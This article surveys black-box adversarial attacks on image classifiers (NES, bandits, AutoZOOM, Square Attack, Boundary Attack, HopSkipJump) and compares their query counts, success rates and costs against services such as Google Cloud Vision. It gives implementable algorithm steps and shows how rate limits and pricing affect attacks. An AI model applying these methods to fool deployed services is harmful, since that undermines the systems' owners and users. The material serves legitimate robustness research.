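A test prompt for language models in Carlini's *Initial Query* includes an older copy of one leaderboard. The top model, a RaWideResNet-70-16 published in 2023, had an accuracy of 93.27 percent on clean images and 71.07 percent under AutoAttack. The models listed suggest that this is the CIFAR-10 ranking for an L∞ budget of 8/255. At that budget, Mądry and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 44.04 percent, so defences improved by about 27 points in six years. AutoAttack still made the top model misclassify about 22 percent of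 the test images, in addition to the 7 percent it got wrong without an attack. The copy seems to date from 2024, so its top result may no longer be the record.

Developers who tune a defence against AutoAttack may end up with a model that resists few other attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, with a warning where the AutoAttack result may be unreliable. Outside researchers can submit stronger attacks and adaptive tests. The lowest known accuracy is safer to quote, though it is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

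## Black-box attacks that need fewer queries

ZOO uses two queries each time it estimates the slope for one pixel value. Later attacks get information about many values from each query, and the best of them often fool Inception v3 with a few hundred queries or fewer. Part of this reduction comes from an easier goal, since most of the later attacks stop at the first misclassification within a fixed query limit.

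### Random directions instead of single values

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES), which change every pixel value at once in a random direction. For random directions u_1 to u_m, with entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is:

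gradient ≈ average over i of [(F(x + σ·u_i) − F(x − σ·u_i)) / (2σ)] · u_i

F is the target class's probability, and σ, set to 0.001, controls the size of the test changes. The expression in square brackets is the slope along one direction, which takes two queries to measure.

On the two-pixel classifier, the C and W penalty for target C has the gradient (8, 0) at (0.5, 0.5). Its slope along the direction (0.6, −0.8) is 4.8, which gives the estimate 4.8·(0.6, −0.8) = (2.88, −3.84). The second entry should be 0, but a small step against this estimate still lowers the penalty. The same is true of any direction not perpendicular to the gradient. The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives the estimate (5.12, 3.84), and the two estimates add up to the gradient (8, 0).

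Recovering the full gradient would take as many directions as there are pixel values, but an attack can work with a few dozen. Suppose every entry of Inception v3's gradient has the same size and an attacker has 50 queries. Measuring one pixel value at a time, as ZOO does, gives the correct sign for 25 of the 268,203 values, and the attack moves only those. Using 25 random directions instead gives an estimate for every value, with about 50.4 percent of the signs correct, so about 2,000 more values move in the right direction than in the wrong one. With the same step size per value, the loss changes about 80 times as much as it would from moving 25 values.

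This approach suits an L∞ limit, which restricts how much each value can change but not how many values change. Changing every input value of Inception v3 by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of about 5.2, which is more than ZOO's total change to the bagel image.

Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate in projected gradient descent, with steps of 0.01 and an L∞ budget of 0.05. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, and allowed up to a million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2 percent of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They did not run ZOO, because it minimises a different distance.

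Two details in the paper could mislead a programmer. The text describes a population of 50 made of mirrored pairs, which means 25 directions, but the printed algorithm draws 50 directions and makes 100 queries. The printed update also subtracts the gradient estimate, which is correct for the gradient of a loss but would make the target less likely if the gradient were of the target's probability.

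### Reusing gradients and grouping pixels

*Prior Convictions* gives further evidence that a rough gradient is enough. One experiment used the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20 percent of the gradient's coordinates and random signs for the rest. A single sign step with a budget of 0.05 still fooled Inception v3 on more than 60 percent of images.

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any large improvement therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and the paper identifies two kinds. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction), and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries.

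The resulting method treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a player learns only the outcome of the action they choose. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient, v, throughout the attack:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Query the image moved slightly along v + δ·u, then along v − δ·u, where δ is a constant.
3. Shift v towards u if the first query gave the higher loss, and away from u if it gave the lower one.
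4. Move the image along v, and keep v for the next step.

The attack uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels by storing one number per colour channel for each 6-by-6-pixel tile, which reduces v from 268,203 entries to about 7,500.

The next table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, all successes | Mean queries, images NES also fooled |
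|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reusing gradients | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, reusing gradients and grouping pixels | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Reusing gradients took 30 percent fewer queries than NES on images where both attacks succeeded. It seems to need slightly more queries overall only because it also succeeds on harder images.

Under L2, the full method cut the failure rate from 34.4 to 15.5 percent and the mean number of queries from 2,938 to 1,858. On VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, it did worse than NES under L2, failing on 17.2 percent of images compared with 11.6 percent, although nobody had tuned either attack for that model.

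### AutoZOOM and the learned smaller space

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, kept ZOO's goal of a small L2 change and its penalty on log-probabilities, but replaced its slope estimates with random directions:

gradient ≈ b·[(f(x + β·u) − f(x)) / β]·u

Here u has length 1, β is a small step and b is a scaling constant. Until it first succeeds, the attack uses one direction per iteration, which takes two queries instead of ZOO's 256. It can then average several directions to reduce the distortion, though the benefit levels off at about four directions.

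AutoZOOM searches for a small perturbation and enlarges it with a decoder. The decoder can be simple image resizing, as in ZOO, or half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Training the autoencoder takes unlabelled images but no queries to the target. Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images with Inception v3:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success |
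|---|---|---|
| ZOO, resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

Almost all of the reduction in queries comes from the random directions. AutoZOOM's autoencoder cut queries by only 5 percent on ImageNet, though by more than half on CIFAR-10. AutoZOOM did need the smaller search space on ImageNet, where it found no adversarial example within 200,000 queries when it searched all the pixel values.

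ZOO may have been at a disadvantage in this test. All four attacks worked in a space with 1.15 percent of the original values, about the size of a 32 by 32 colour image, so ZOO apparently ran without the gradual enlargement it had needed for the bagel. It also made smaller changes, with about a third of AutoZOOM's per-pixel distortion at first success. Neither point comes close to explaining why ZOO needed more than 150 times as many queries.

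The reduction in queries is smaller on small images. With the same starting constant of 10 and simple resizing, AutoZOOM needed 612 queries to reach its first success on MNIST and 624 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13,325 and 10,015 for ZOO.

### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. Their attack proposes a random change, sends one query, and keeps the change if the loss falls. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the true class's lead over the strongest other class. The L∞ version works as follows:

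1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in a stripe up or down by the full budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether its pixels sit at the top or the bottom of their allowed range.
3. Query the new image, and keep it if the loss is lower.
4. Repeat with new squares, which shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

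On an Inception v3 input, the squares shrink from 67 pixels across to 4 over 10,000 queries.

Successful L∞ perturbations usually change nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so the attack only considers images changed this way. On the two-pixel classifier with a budget of 0.3, this leaves four candidates, which are (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). The classifier labels the first two C, so a random starting image is misclassified half the time.

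Squares work well because a convolutional network scans the image with small square filters, and a square patch fills more filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed squares with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91.

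They compared the attack with earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the untargeted results for Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Budget | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | L∞ 0.05 | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| SignHunter, which estimates only gradient signs | L∞ 0.05 | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | L∞ 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
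| Bandits | L2 5 | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 |
| Square Attack | L2 5 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |

On VGG-16 the L∞ median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images. However, the L∞ budget of 0.05 allows visible changes of almost 13 brightness levels. With an imperceptible budget of 4/255, the failure rate on Inception v3 rose to 5.4 percent and the mean number of queries to 1,013.

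### Targeted attacks on one model

The same classifier, Inception v3, allows a rough comparison of targeted attacks from different papers:

| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Smallest L2 change | 76% | Mean 2,226,405 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | Smallest L2 change | 100% | Mean 13,525 |
| NES | L∞ at most 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| Bandits | L∞ at most 0.05 | 92.5% | Mean 25,341, median 18,053 |
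| Square Attack | L∞ at most 0.05 | 100% | Mean 4,584, median 2,859 |

Bandits and Square Attack had a limit of 100,000 queries, a tenth of the limit for NES. Differences in tuning may explain the bandit attack's poor result, which conflicts with its clear lead over NES in untargeted tests, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Square Attack's lead over the other L∞ attacks is much more certain. It does not lead under L2, where its targeted version failed on 33.5 percent of images with a perturbation budget of 5, compared with 24.5 percent for bandits.

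### When the service returns only a label

Many services return fewer scores than these attacks need. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a model that returned only its top class and that class's probability. Their attack starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original image while keeping the target as the top class. It succeeded on 93.6 percent of images at the same L∞ budget, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used this approach to make Google's Cloud Vision service label a picture of skiers as a dog, with a budget of 0.1.

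When the probability was hidden as well, the attack estimated how secure the target label was by adding random noise to the image and counting how often the classifier still returned that label. It succeeded on 90 of 100 images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a simpler method, the Boundary Attack. It also starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. At each iteration, it takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original image constant, then a small step towards the original. It rejects any step that restores the correct label. The attack adjusts the size of the random step so that about half of these steps leave the image misclassified, and it stops when it can't get any closer to the original.

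An attacker who sees only the predicted label can find very small changes that fool the classifier, given enough queries. The scores reported by Brendel and colleagues correspond to median L2 distances on Inception v3 of about 0.13 for the Boundary Attack and 0.14 for C and W. On MNIST, the distances are about 1.7 and 1.3. The comparison probably understates what C and W can do, because the attack ran with default settings and did worse than DeepFool on ImageNet, the reverse of Carlini and Wagner's own result.

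The Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those answers to estimate a direction. Their attack first finds a point on the decision boundary by bisecting the line between the misclassified image and the original. It then tries small random changes around that point and computes:

direction ≈ average of (result × change)

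The result is +1 if the model misclassifies the changed image and −1 if it doesn't. The attack moves in this direction, returns to the boundary by bisection, and repeats.

On the two-pixel classifier, (0.25, 0.5) lies on the boundary between A and C. Small changes in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) give A, and those in the directions (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) give C. If we multiply each direction by 1 for C or −1 for A, the average is (−0.6, 0), so the attacker learns from four labels to darken the first pixel and leave the second alone. Away from the boundary, all four labels would be the same and the estimate would be useless.

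The table gives median distances on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted, L2 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, L2 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted, L2 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted, L2 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, L∞ | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
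| HopSkipJump, targeted, L∞ | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance was still above 0.05. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed a median of 11 queries to succeed within that distance on a ResNet-50. If the two tests are comparable, hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries an untargeted attack needs about a hundredfold. The effect is larger for targeted attacks, where the median distance was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

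Chen, Jordan and Wainwright write that untargeted HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare it with the mean L2 distance for targeted Carlini and Wagner attacks, 0.96. The mean for untargeted Carlini and Wagner attacks was 0.32, well below HopSkipJump's median of 0.84 after 20,000 queries.

A more recent label-only attack, *ADBA* (2024), compares two directions without locating the boundary exactly. It tests both at the same distance from the original, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. On the two-pixel classifier at a distance of 0.3, the direction (−1, 0) gives C and (−0.6, −0.8) gives A, so two queries are enough to compare them. Bisecting along each direction would take many more. *ADBA* reports higher success within a limited number of queries on six image classifiers.

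### Adversarially trained models

Black-box attacks can come close to white-box ones on some, but not all, adversarially trained models. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25 percent, while the best white-box attack reduced it to 88.13. On an MNIST model trained with TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58 percent, beating the previous record of 93.33. These results took up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or a million queries, per image. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack with 5,000 queries left accuracy nine points higher than the full AutoAttack did.

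The choice of black-box attack matters even more when a tester measures changes with a different distance from the one used in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues took the MNIST model, trained only against L∞ changes, and attacked it with an L2 budget of 2. Its accuracy was 95.9 percent under SignHunter, 80.1 percent under bandits and 16.7 percent under Square Attack, so a tester who had run only SignHunter would have called the model highly robust.

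Square Attack is still used in AutoAttack, and *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) calls it a strong baseline. But the comparisons that ranked it first come from its own paper and include only attacks published by 2020, so they aren't evidence that it still needs the fewest queries.

### Assumptions about access

Most of these results assume that the attacker receives a probability for every class, which is often unrealistic. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for a varying number of labels, and the scores did not add up to 1. Google Photos showed labels without scores.

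The experiments also assume that the service answers any number of nearly identical queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that a service could treat such a series as fraud and block it. They also report that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, ZOO's mean of 2.2 million queries would take about 21 hours, and Square Attack's targeted mean of 4,584 would take less than three minutes. At the price that Ilyas and colleagues quote for the image service Clarifai, $2.40 per thousand queries, ZOO would cost about $5,300 per image and Square Attack about $11.

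Rounding in image files interferes with some of these attacks, as it does with ZOO. NES's test changes have a standard deviation of a quarter of a brightness level, so rounding erases about 95 percent of the individual changes in the first test images. HopSkipJump's formula gives much smaller test changes, about 0.0000002 per value for a 224 by 224 colour image at an L2 distance of 10 from the original, and rounding would erase all of them. The attack would therefore need larger test changes to work through an upload form, even though it needs only a label from the classifier. Square Attack avoids this problem because, at a budget of 0.05, each proposal moves a value by up to 25 levels.

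### ZOO as a baseline

ZOO is no longer a useful baseline for query counts. A new attack could need a hundred times fewer queries than ZOO and still need more than AutoZOOM, which has the same goal. Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded most attacks that minimise the change, including ZOO, from their comparison because those attacks need far more queries. AutoZOOM is a better baseline for small L2 changes, Square Attack for a fixed budget, and HopSkipJump for a service that returns only labels.

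ZOO remains useful to a tester who owns the model and wants to check C and W's gradients on small images.
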